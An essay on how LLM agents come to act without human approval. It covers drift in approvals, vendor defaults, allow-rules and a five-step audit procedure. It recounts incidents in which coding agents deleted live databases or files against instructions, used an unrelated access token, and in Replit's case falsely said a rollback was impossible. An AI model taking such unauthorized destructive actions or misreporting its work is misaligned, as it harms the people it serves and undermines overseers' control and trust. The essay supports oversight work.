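# Letting LLM agents act unattended: by habit or by recorded decision

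## What it means to let an agent act unattended

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, with tools that let it change things, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. Each use of a tool is an action. Teams usually check an agent's actions at first and later stop checking some of them. An action is unattended when it takes effect without a person approving it first. An agent has permission for a kind of action when it has standing authority to take actions of that kind unattended. An agent can have permission in this sense even if nobody decided to give it, and often no one on the team can say who allowed what, when, or on what evidence.

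### How an action happens

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software reads the request, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another request.

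Suppose an online shop uses an LLM agent for customer support, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The model requests the order record, and the shop's software fetches it. The model then requests a refund, giving the order number and an amount, and the software sends the payment. No money moves until the software sends it, so the shop can have the software do anything else first, including wait for a person to review the request.

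Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. These operations have usually finished before the developer's program can intervene, so the developer's choice is mostly whether to switch the tools on.

### Where a person can stand

Requiring approval for each action puts a person in that gap. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, another page of developer documentation, gives the example of a support agent with a tool for canceling orders. The tool's definition includes a one-line setting, needsApproval, that makes the program record a pending request and wait until someone approves or rejects it. Without that line, the program cancels the order immediately. In OpenAI's sample program, a loop approves every pending request in place of a reviewer. That is fine for a demonstration, but a team that copied it unchanged would have an approval step and still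 cancel orders without anyone reviewing them.

Whether an action is unattended also depends on what the person approved. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides from 2026, teaches that an approval should cover one exact action in one exact state, never a goal. Someone who approves "fix grades and notify everyone" has seen neither the grades nor the list of recipients, since the agent works those out afterwards. Every action the agent takes toward that goal is unattended, even though a person approved the goal.

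In the other positions, a person gets involved only after the action. They can review all the finished work, check a sample of it, or just receive a notice that the action happened. The action is unattended in all three cases, but they differ in how soon and how surely someone finds a mistake. If the shop reviews every refund in the evening, it will have a chance to catch each wrong one, perhaps early enough to get the money back. If it checks one in ten, it will miss most errors but still get a fair idea of how often the agent makes them. If it relies on notices, they will help only if somebody reads them.

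Review after an agent acts works best when the reviewer can still prevent the consequences. A coding agent may edit files unattended in a separate copy of a program, while a person reads the changes before they reach the live version. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that developers build around models, describes agents that run alone until a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step, and then stop to ask. It treats the degree of autonomy as a setting that a team can adjust for each task and tool. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise argues that autonomy can be "a deliberate design decision", and sorts it by the user's role, from operator down to observer.

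Letting an agent act unattended can be a deliberate decision, but it doesn't have to be. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes "persistent trust grants", which let a reviewer approve a pattern of operation once so that later matching operations run without asking. AWS considers them useful for truly routine work, but warns that they change when a person exercises judgment. Such a grant gives the agent real permission to act unattended, even if the reviewer approved it hastily while busy.

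### Ability, score, access and decision

People discussing whether an agent is "ready" tend to conflate four different facts about it. One is its score in an evaluation, a test that runs the agent on a set of cases and grades the results.

| Fact about the agent | Where it comes from | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| What it is able to do | The model, its instructions and its tools | Read a complaint and work out a refund of any size |
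| How it scored in an evaluation | A test on particular cases at a particular time | The share of test complaints for which it proposed the right refund |
| What its credentials and settings let it do | Keys, account rights and approval switches | Any payment the shop's payment key allows, with approval on or off |
| What a responsible person has decided it may do | Someone with the authority to accept the risk | The refunds a manager has said it may pay unattended |

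An agent may be able to do a task alone well before anyone decides to let it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ExxonMobil that finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, diagnoses the cause and launches a repair job. The paper rates the system as able to do this open-ended work alone. The company still has a person supervise it and approve the consequential steps, because a repair job that runs without oversight can corrupt other data downstream. The paper compares this to employment, where someone may be able to do a task but still need a signature first. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, argues more generally that capability is a property of the system, while permission depends on the setting. For example, being able to administer medication does not give a machine the authority to do so in a clinic.

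An agent's evaluation score can become out of date even if the agent hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent allowed to trade alone after an evaluation that made specific assumptions about volatility and liquidity. If the market is then severely disrupted, the agent's model, strategy and credentials stay the same, but its score is no longer evidence about the market it is trading in. Shajari would then limit the agent to smaller positions, trades approved by a person, or recommendations only. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes a related gap that exists even in calm conditions: safety benchmarks hold the user's role fixed and test whether the model behaved safely. Their scores don't reflect whether a person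 could have stopped or undone the action, because that depends on how a team deploys the agent.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental firms, although nobody there had decided to let it delete live data. The agent was working on a task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* relates, from founder Jer Crane's account, that the agent tried to fix the problem with an access token intended for a limited function. The token actually carried broad rights over the company's hosting, and no step required approval, so a single call deleted the database together with its backups. Crane said this took nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, and the hosting provider later recovered the data.

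In July 2025, a company founder was building software with Replit's coding agent. The founder had declared a code freeze and repeated the instruction, but the agent deleted the production database anyway. A responsible person had decided against changes, but that decision existed only as words in the agent's instructions. According to the UT Austin slides, the failure came from a credential that reached both the development and the production systems. The agent's access allowed the deletion, and the software did not enforce the founder's decision.

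### Drift and the recorded decision

Drift is the growth of unattended action through habits, settings and defaults, with no recorded decision. For example, a reviewer approves a whole pattern of actions to save time, or a developer copies a tool definition and leaves out the line that requires approval. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word differently, for an agent that goes beyond its authorized scope step by step while trying to do a good job, for instance by accessing more data than the task requires. Drift as defined here can happen even if the agent's behavior doesn't change, because people check it less.

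OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows." OpenAI does not say how to test that confidence or who should judge it. A team could therefore follow the advice and end up with an agent issuing refunds unattended, without anyone having decided to allow it.

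A recorded decision is a written statement by a named person of what an agent may do unattended, on what evidence, within what limits and until when. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has long asked for something similar before a federal computer system goes into operation. Under the 2018 revision of NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, a senior official must explicitly accept the risk of running the system. The decision comes with terms and conditions, an end date or a review schedule, and any events that should trigger a new review. The full federal procedure is far too elaborate for a business with one support agent, but those elements would fit on a page.

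Denial is one of NIST's types of authorization decision. An official who finds the risk unacceptable, and sees no immediate way to reduce it, refuses authorization; if the system is already running, it stops. A second system at ExxonMobil is an example with agents. It helps engineers in oil and gas fields work through about 20,000 field reports a year. The company confines it to giving advice, although Zheng and colleagues judge it capable of carrying out tasks under supervision. They give three reasons for the limit: engineers have no independent source to check its outputs against, the reports take engineering judgment to interpret, and wrongly sized equipment cannot be removed once it is down the well. They add that small, reversible subtasks could move to supervised action as automatic checks for them mature. The paper does not measure the harm this refusal prevented, so it serves here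 as a worked example of refusing with reasons.

Without such a record, a refusal looks the same as a question nobody has asked, because the approval switch is on in both cases. An engineer who joins the team a year later cannot tell whether someone weighed the risk and said no or whether the switch came with the sample code, and may turn it off in good conscience. The reviewers cannot tell whether they are guarding against a known danger or following a routine. Silence does not count as a yes either. The UT Austin slides tell students never to let software treat an unavailable operator as implied permission.

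### The refund example

All the numbers for the imaginary shop are invented. Its agent proposes 200 refunds a day, 160 small ones of up to $100 and 40 larger ones. Having a person review a refund costs $1. A wrong small refund costs the shop $80, and a wrong large one costs $600.

At first, a person approves every refund, so the agent has no permission to issue refunds of either size unattended. The shop spends $200 a day on review, $160 of it on small refunds. A mistake on a large refund costs as much as seven and a half mistakes on small ones, which is a reason to consider the two groups separately. A manager might let the agent issue small refunds unattended but not large ones, or allow neither for now. Either choice would be a recorded decision if the manager signed it and wrote down the evidence, the limits and an end date. So far the approval switch is on, and nobody at the shop has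 written anything about when to turn it off.

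## How review lapses without anyone deciding

A team can lose its review of an agent's actions in ordinary ways. Reviewers get used to clicking "approve". Someone tells the software to stop asking about a command, or writes a rule that covers more than they intended. The vendor changes a default setting. A developer gives the agent another tool or a key with broader access, or replaces the model with a newer one. People do these things for practical reasons, usually in the middle of other work, and seldom think of them as decisions about what an agent may do alone.

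Most of the figures on how review lapses come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it originally asked by default before every file write and every command. Anthropic can count how users answer these requests, but it also sells the product. The users are mostly programmers, whose work is easier to test and undo than, for example, issuing a refund.

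### Clicking without reading

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported a 93% approval rate for prompts, but the rise since then could as easily come from new users or different commands as from users paying less attention.

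Neither rate proves that people have stopped reading. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a reviewer who read every one might also approve 97%. People also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command. Reviewers' responses to a bad request are more informative, and most of the 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

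Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer in Amazon's security division, expects reviewers' attention to fade quickly. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Brandwine compares them to nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but stop doing so after weeks of false alarms. Brandwine offers this as experience and gives no measurements.

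When reviewers start approving actions out of habit, no setting changes, and they may not notice it themselves. The log still shows a named person approving every action, just as it would if the review were careful, so a manager sees no reason to worry. The signs are indirect, such as approvals a second apart or months without a rejection. Strictly speaking, these actions are still attended, since a person approved each one, but the imaginary shop would be paying $200 a day for very little.

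### Rules that outlast the task

When a user chooses "don't ask again", approving one command also permits later ones like it. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either done this for Bash, a program that runs typed commands, or used a mode that bypasses all permission checks. That figure includes anyone who has done either once, so a better guide to everyday practice is the 25% of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode. These users have been warned, since the name of the command-line option includes the words "dangerously skip permissions", but their employers may not know they use it.

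An allow-rule is a line in a settings file that approves every command matching a pattern. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of the people actively using Claude Code in a text terminal had written such a rule for Bash themselves. Anthropic adds that "5% allow any shell command outright, and another 43% have interpreter rules" that are "essentially equivalent in practice". An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Someone who lets the agent run any command beginning with "python" probably has test scripts in mind, but a Python script can also delete a folder or upload it to a stranger's server.

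The wording leaves open whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. About 48% of users let the agent run any shell command without review if the shares are of all active users, and about 24% if they are only of those with a rule. Anthropic adds that "that share" is "growing roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks", but doesn't specify which share.

Whoever writes a rule notices it once, while writing it. The rule then stays in a settings file, often in that person's home directory, where colleagues have no reason to look. Because the file preserves the rule's pattern, it leaves a better trace than habit does. But the rule has no stated reason or end date, and it stays in effect long after the task that prompted it.

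### The vendor changes the default

In auto mode, Claude Code stops asking the user and sends proposed actions to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each one before it runs. Claude Code can read files and edit files inside the project without this check. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The actions that the classifier allows are unattended because no person approves them, even though a model has checked them.

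Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on March 24, 2026, and made it generally available on July 10. On August 7 it announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Hall (2026) reported the change in *PSA* on the day it took effect. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through its API or a cloud platform still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month.

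On October 22 Anthropic announced a wider change that would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became their default, but Anthropic gave no date for that. Auto mode is now available through every provider, according to Anthropic's documentation, but it isn't necessarily the default, so an organization has to check its own settings to see which mode its sessions start in.

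In August, users who had never set a default received a notice in the product. Some who had chosen another mode got a one-time prompt, and nothing changed where a Team administrator had fixed the default. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) describes switching to auto mode earlier by choice, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong. Vonk writes that a default is different because it "also applies to everyone who never thought about it." Anthropic's dated announcement records the change, but a team that never set a mode will find no record of it in its own files.

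Anthropic did have evidence for the new default. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give, because a model graded the sessions and people who choose auto mode may use it for different work. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier missed about nine (17%).

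The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode is a clear improvement for users who had been bypassing every check, but it may well be worse for a team whose reviewers read each request. The new default applied to both alike.

Old allow-rules also remain in the settings file when a user switches to auto mode. Auto mode suspends the broad ones, which would let commands skip the classifier, but they apply again as soon as the user changes mode. Narrow rules still apply in auto mode, before a command reaches the classifier. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a narrow rule can still let a destructive command through if the rule's author did not foresee some option or file name.

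Defaults can also widen what an assistant does. In September 2026 Anthropic merged its chat product with Cowork, which can run code and work on files, for customers on its Pro and Max plans. The merged version reached Enterprise plans in October, as Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reported that it was off in existing organizations and due to turn on by default on November 16. Running the code in an isolated space on Anthropic's servers and giving the user the finished work to review limits the harm. But if an administrator did nothing, an ordinary chat could then turn into agent work without the user choosing it.

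### New tools, keys and models

A permission often names a job, such as answering customers, but what the agent can do depends on its tools and keys. If a developer adds a tool for canceling orders, the agent can cancel orders unless someone also adds an approval step. A replacement key can also give the agent more access, even if its tools stay the same. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database using a token with far broader rights than its purpose required.

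Matt Garman, the head of AWS, wrote in November 2026 that an agent should at most inherit the permissions of the employee it works for, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). He expects many jobs to need less. This works well as an upper limit, but if an agent inherits permissions automatically, it gains access to every new system the employee does, and the manager who grants that access is thinking about the employee, not the agent.

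When someone gives an agent a new tool or key, the person who agreed to let it work alone may not know. The change is recorded in the code history and in the records of the company that issued the key, but someone has to compare these with the approval settings to see that the agent can now do more unattended. This is harder in large companies, whose agents run on several clouds and inside other firms' software. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that the industry has not fully solved the problem of governing these agents together.

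Developers can also loosen a restriction that someone above them thought was fixed. In Claude Code, a developer's personal exception can override some of an organization's blocking rules, so the agent can do more even though the security team's settings look the same. For actions that must never run, Anthropic's documentation recommends a stricter kind of rule that developers cannot override.

A model upgrade can change an agent's behavior while its tools, keys and permission stay the same. The team's reviews of the old model's work are evidence about the old model. The new one may make fewer mistakes, but it may also make different ones or take more steps before it stops to ask. The engineer who makes the switch will be aware of it, but will probably think of it in terms of quality, speed and cost. The switch is recorded as a version number in the configuration, or not at all if the configuration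 is set to use the latest model.

The checks around the model can change too. Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* found that auto mode appeared with some models and not with others, so changing the model can change which kinds of approval a team can choose. A team that keeps Anthropic's built-in classifier rules also gets each revision of them. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a practitioner's notes on the product, records that a September 19 release moved the classifier to the server side by default, with an opt-out on some cloud platforms. These changes may all be improvements, but a team that doesn't read release notes won't know about them.

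### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's oversight of Claude Code varies with experience. Manual approval was still the default at the time. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

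The longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic saw no jumps when it released new models, and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. It also sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

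Anthropic reads the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. A newcomer who approves each step can refuse at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users still review the agent's work, but they do it while the agent runs instead of beforehand, which may suit work that people can test and undo. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarized the same study less favorably, as more freedom without much more intervention.

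The reasons for interrupting only partly support Anthropic's interpretation. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that someone was following the work. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It adds that some of the shift may reflect the product's design, since everyone started on manual approval by default.

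The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The study's curves cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Part of the rise in auto-approval may come from heavy users who preferred to work that way from the start.

An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention during that turn. In the other 91% of turns, the user may have watched and been satisfied, or may not have been watching. The averages also don't show whether people interrupt in the same sessions where they use auto-approval. Nor can usage figures show whether an employer agreed to any of this. A company that tested the agent for a month and signed a permission could have the same 40% as one where everybody got tired of the prompts. The argument about interruptions hardly applies to the refund agent, because a payment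 goes out too quickly for anyone to stop it.

*The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026), from the security vendor JumpCloud, reports that 25% of surveyed organizations require human review before an agent takes a high-risk action, down from 40% six months earlier. The share that let agents take such actions with no human involved rose from 11% to 26%. Only 21% have governance controls for machine credentials, the kind of key agents use.

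JumpCloud has a commercial interest in alarming its readers, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but different companies may have answered in the two rounds. Krishna blames teams that quietly remove checkpoints. The figures fit that explanation, but also fit companies dropping review after a proper decision.

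### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" while studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of the booster rockets, and all seven people aboard died. NASA had been finding damaged O-rings after flights for years. A presidential commission concluded that managers under schedule pressure had broken the agency's rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) writes that she expected the records to confirm this but found that the supposed violations she examined had followed NASA's procedures.

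Launch after launch, engineers found damage, treated it as a possible danger, analyzed it and then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. Once the next flight succeeded, that judgment became a precedent. NASA gradually accepted more erosion, and its engineers and managers agreed at each step. The warnings also came to seem less serious, because several flights might come back undamaged after a fix, and when damage became frequent it began to look routine.

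In December 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea of normalization of deviance to AI. In passages quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), he argues that companies treat language models' output as reliable even though models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has planted text for them to read. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax or skip human oversight. He says they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." His argument is based on observation, and it fits well with the ways review lapses, especially when people click through approvals out of habit.

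Rehberger and Brandwine are both thinking of people who cut corners and get away with it. Vaughan found that drift happened at NASA even though officials signed and recorded a waiver when they made an exception to a rule, which suggests that paperwork alone doesn't prevent it. A four-level review before each flight was supposed to catch such problems, but it ratified the pattern instead. By the time a risk assessment reached the top level, thick packets of charts and day-long arguments had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. A recorded decision about an agent could fail in the same way if each renewal just cites the one before. Whoever renews it should go back to the original standard and look at actual results.

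A team that has stopped reviewing its agent's work sees less of what goes wrong than NASA did before the Challenger disaster. NASA's engineers could examine the boosters when they came back and work out what had gone wrong, as Vaughan explains in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. They saw the damage but misjudged it. If nobody checks an agent's refunds, a wrong one looks like all the others, and customers seldom report being refunded too much.

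### A procedure for finding drift

Drift is hard to see while it happens, but a team can find it afterwards by listing what an agent does unattended and checking where each permission came from. According to Observer, the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain recommends logging what agents do and making named people responsible for them. The team's search has five steps.

1. List every action the agent can take. Work from its tool definitions and the rights attached to its keys, since people's descriptions of its job will leave things out. Include any tools that run on the vendor's servers.
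2. Mark the actions that take effect without a person's approval. Check the approval switches, personal settings files, "don't ask again" rules and the mode in which sessions start. Then compare the list with the activity logs. This is much easier if the agent has its own identity. Amazon's logs, The Next Web reports, record that an agent did something on behalf of a named employee, so nobody mistakes it for the employee's own work.
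3. For each marked action, ask who allowed it, when, on what evidence and for which configuration. "Who" has to be a person with the authority to accept the risk. "It's the default" explains how the permission arose but doesn't answer the question. The evidence should be older than the permission, and the configuration should match the one now running.
4. Treat a missing answer as drift. The permission may still be a good idea, but somebody has to decide that. In the meantime, restore approval for anything costly or hard to undo.
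5. Look at the actions that people do still approve. Find out how long an approval usually takes, when a reviewer last rejected something, and why.

Suppose the shop does this three months after launch. It replaced the agent's model three weeks ago. The manager finds four kinds of action that the agent takes unattended:

| Action | Who allowed it | When | Evidence | Model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
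| Read an order record | The developer | At launch | None written down | Old |
| Pay a refund of up to $25 | A reviewer, by choosing "don't ask again" | 30 days ago | None | Old |
| Email a customer | A developer, by adding a tool | Two months ago | A few test messages | Old |
| Cancel an order | Nobody; it came with an update to the order tool | Two weeks ago | None | New |

None of the four permissions has a complete set of answers. The reviewer who let the agent pay refunds of $25 or less without approval only wanted to get through a busy afternoon. About 70 of the 160 small refunds a day fall within that limit, so the agent has since paid some 2,100 refunds unattended. The manager lets the agent keep reading orders and records that decision with a review date. Emails, cancellations and refunds of every size now need approval, so all 200 refunds a day wait for a person again.

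The larger refunds never lost their approval step, so they are not in the table. The manager checks the log and finds that reviewers have approved all 1,960 of them over the past seven weeks, mostly within three seconds. Either the agent handles large refunds very well or the reviewers have not been reading them. To find out which, the manager will have to check some of the old cases by hand, along with a sample of the 2,100 small ones.

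## What happens when permission comes too early

Permission comes too early when an agent can act unattended before anyone has checked how reliably it handles that kind of action in real conditions, or how much damage a mistake could do. The shop's manager found the unattended refunds by looking for them, but some companies have learned what their agents could do alone only after an agent deleted live data.

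The best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 involve coding agents, which work fast and often hold credentials with broad permissions. These cases show how permission given too early can go wrong, but not how often it does, because people don't write post-mortems about agents that had too much access but did no harm.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. Lemkin was on the ninth day of building an app with the agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning no changes to the live system. The agent then ran a command to change the structure of the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that this erased data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

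Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent in development deleting live data "should never be possible". Lemkin had already seen the agent ignore code freezes, with less serious results, and kept using it. In a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he recalls getting up early that day to use Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes".

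After the deletion, the agent wrote that a rollback would not work. Lemkin believed it at first, but then recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation would have prevented this deletion regardless of how the agent interpreted Lemkin's instructions. The planning mode would let users enforce a freeze without relying on the agent to follow instructions.

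### Amazon's Kiro and the AWS outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro change an AWS system in mid-December. According to the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire covered both this account and Amazon's rebuttal.

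Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the interruption brief without giving a duration, and did not address the claim that Kiro had deleted the environment. The damage was small by either account. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

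The two sides also disagreed about where in Amazon a second incident had happened. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

According to the Financial Times's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that by default Kiro asks for authorization before acting, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but those involved in this case did not.

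Somebody therefore chose to let Kiro work, but its access came from an engineer's permissions, which were broader than Amazon had expected. None of these accounts mentions a decision about which changes Kiro could make alone, or a test that would have supported one. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reported that management was also pressing staff to use the tool, with a goal of 80% weekly use. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

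Amazon says it has since added numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A second person must now be involved, whether an engineer or an agent is making the changes.

### PocketOS and the forgotten token

In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, deleted PocketOS's database. Founder Jer Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, explains where the agent got the access token. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

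PocketOS had written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. The agent produced this explanation afterwards, so it may not describe what actually led to the deletion, but it does identify a check that the process lacked.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments, so "every token is effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

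Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, which left PocketOS with only a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway recovered all the data, but by then the deletion had harmed PocketOS's customers. People arrived at rental companies on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

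Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and postponed the deletion of backups. In the post, Crane demands changes from Cursor and Railway but lists none to how PocketOS limits its own agents.

Crane also quotes the first reaction of Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper: "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Cooper did not say which evaluations he meant. The ones Abdelwahab describes test Railway's own assistant, which holds destructive operations for the user to review. Good results on those tests would not show what happens when another company's agent calls the API directly.

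### Good results, then a new condition

An agent can do well for a long time and then fail the first time conditions change. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who gave Claude Code 11 repair jobs on copies of some files and told it to leave the originals alone. The first ten went smoothly. The last was to clear out an old test folder containing 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. The agent followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete. The figures are the developer's own, from a Reddit post that is no longer online.

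The ten successful jobs were real evidence, but they gave little indication of how the agent would delete a folder full of links. Something similar happened to Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. According to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, Yue tried an agent called OpenClaw on a test mailbox, and it behaved properly. On her main account, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after she told it to stop.

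A success rate applies only to the kinds of cases tested. Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 500 past complaints and it handles 495 correctly, or 99%. None of the 500 involves a customer who had already got the money back through a bank. If two of the 160 small refunds a day are such cases and the agent pays both, its daily errors rise from about 1.6 to 3.6. The two extra mistakes cost $160 a day, as much as having a person review every small refund.

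Tests can also reward an agent for not checking. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points to a benchmark that scores its database tasks only on the final state of the data. An agent that correctly guesses which record to change gets the same score as one that verifies it first. If an assumption like the one the PocketOS agent described turned out to be true, such a test would count it as a success.

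Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means getting the same result when a task is repeated, and robustness means coping with changes in wording, data or tools. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, covers how often the agent breaks its rules and how serious the consequences are. They apply these categories to three deployments that went wrong after, they write, internal assessments had judged the systems capable:

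| Deployment | What went wrong | Type of unreliability | Test that could have given warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent | It deleted a live database despite instructions | Safety, robustness | Grade how severe its errors are; reword the ban on deletion and see whether it still holds |
| OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser for people | It made a purchase without the user's confirmation | Safety, consistency | Count actions that skip a required confirmation; repeat a task and compare the steps |
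| New York City's business chatbot | It gave businesses illegal advice | Predictability, consistency | Compare its confidence with its accuracy; ask the same question several times |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that such tests could have identified all three weaknesses before release. That is plausible, but they matched the tests to the failures afterwards and did not run them on the three products. A severity test would have exposed Replit's problem only if the test environment had included a database worth protecting and a situation in which the agent might delete it. The chatbot is also a weaker example, because it gave advice and took no actions.

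Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian interpret the same three failures as agents going ahead when a necessary condition had not been met, a problem that "no evaluation metric was designed to catch". Rabanser and colleagues are more optimistic about what metrics can catch. The two views are compatible if suitable tests were possible but nobody ran them before release.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. On the benchmark that simulates customer service, including refunds, the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation across all the models, so the shop has reason to be careful. The researchers report safety separately from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic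 in the remaining 1% can still have a good average. They suggest that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to live use.

### Early signs

Several weaknesses recur in these incidents, and a team can check for them in advance. One is a credential that works in both the test environment and the live system. Replit's agent had such a credential, and the PocketOS agent found one. Checking only the keys the team deliberately gave the agent would have missed the PocketOS token, so the search has to cover every file the agent can read.

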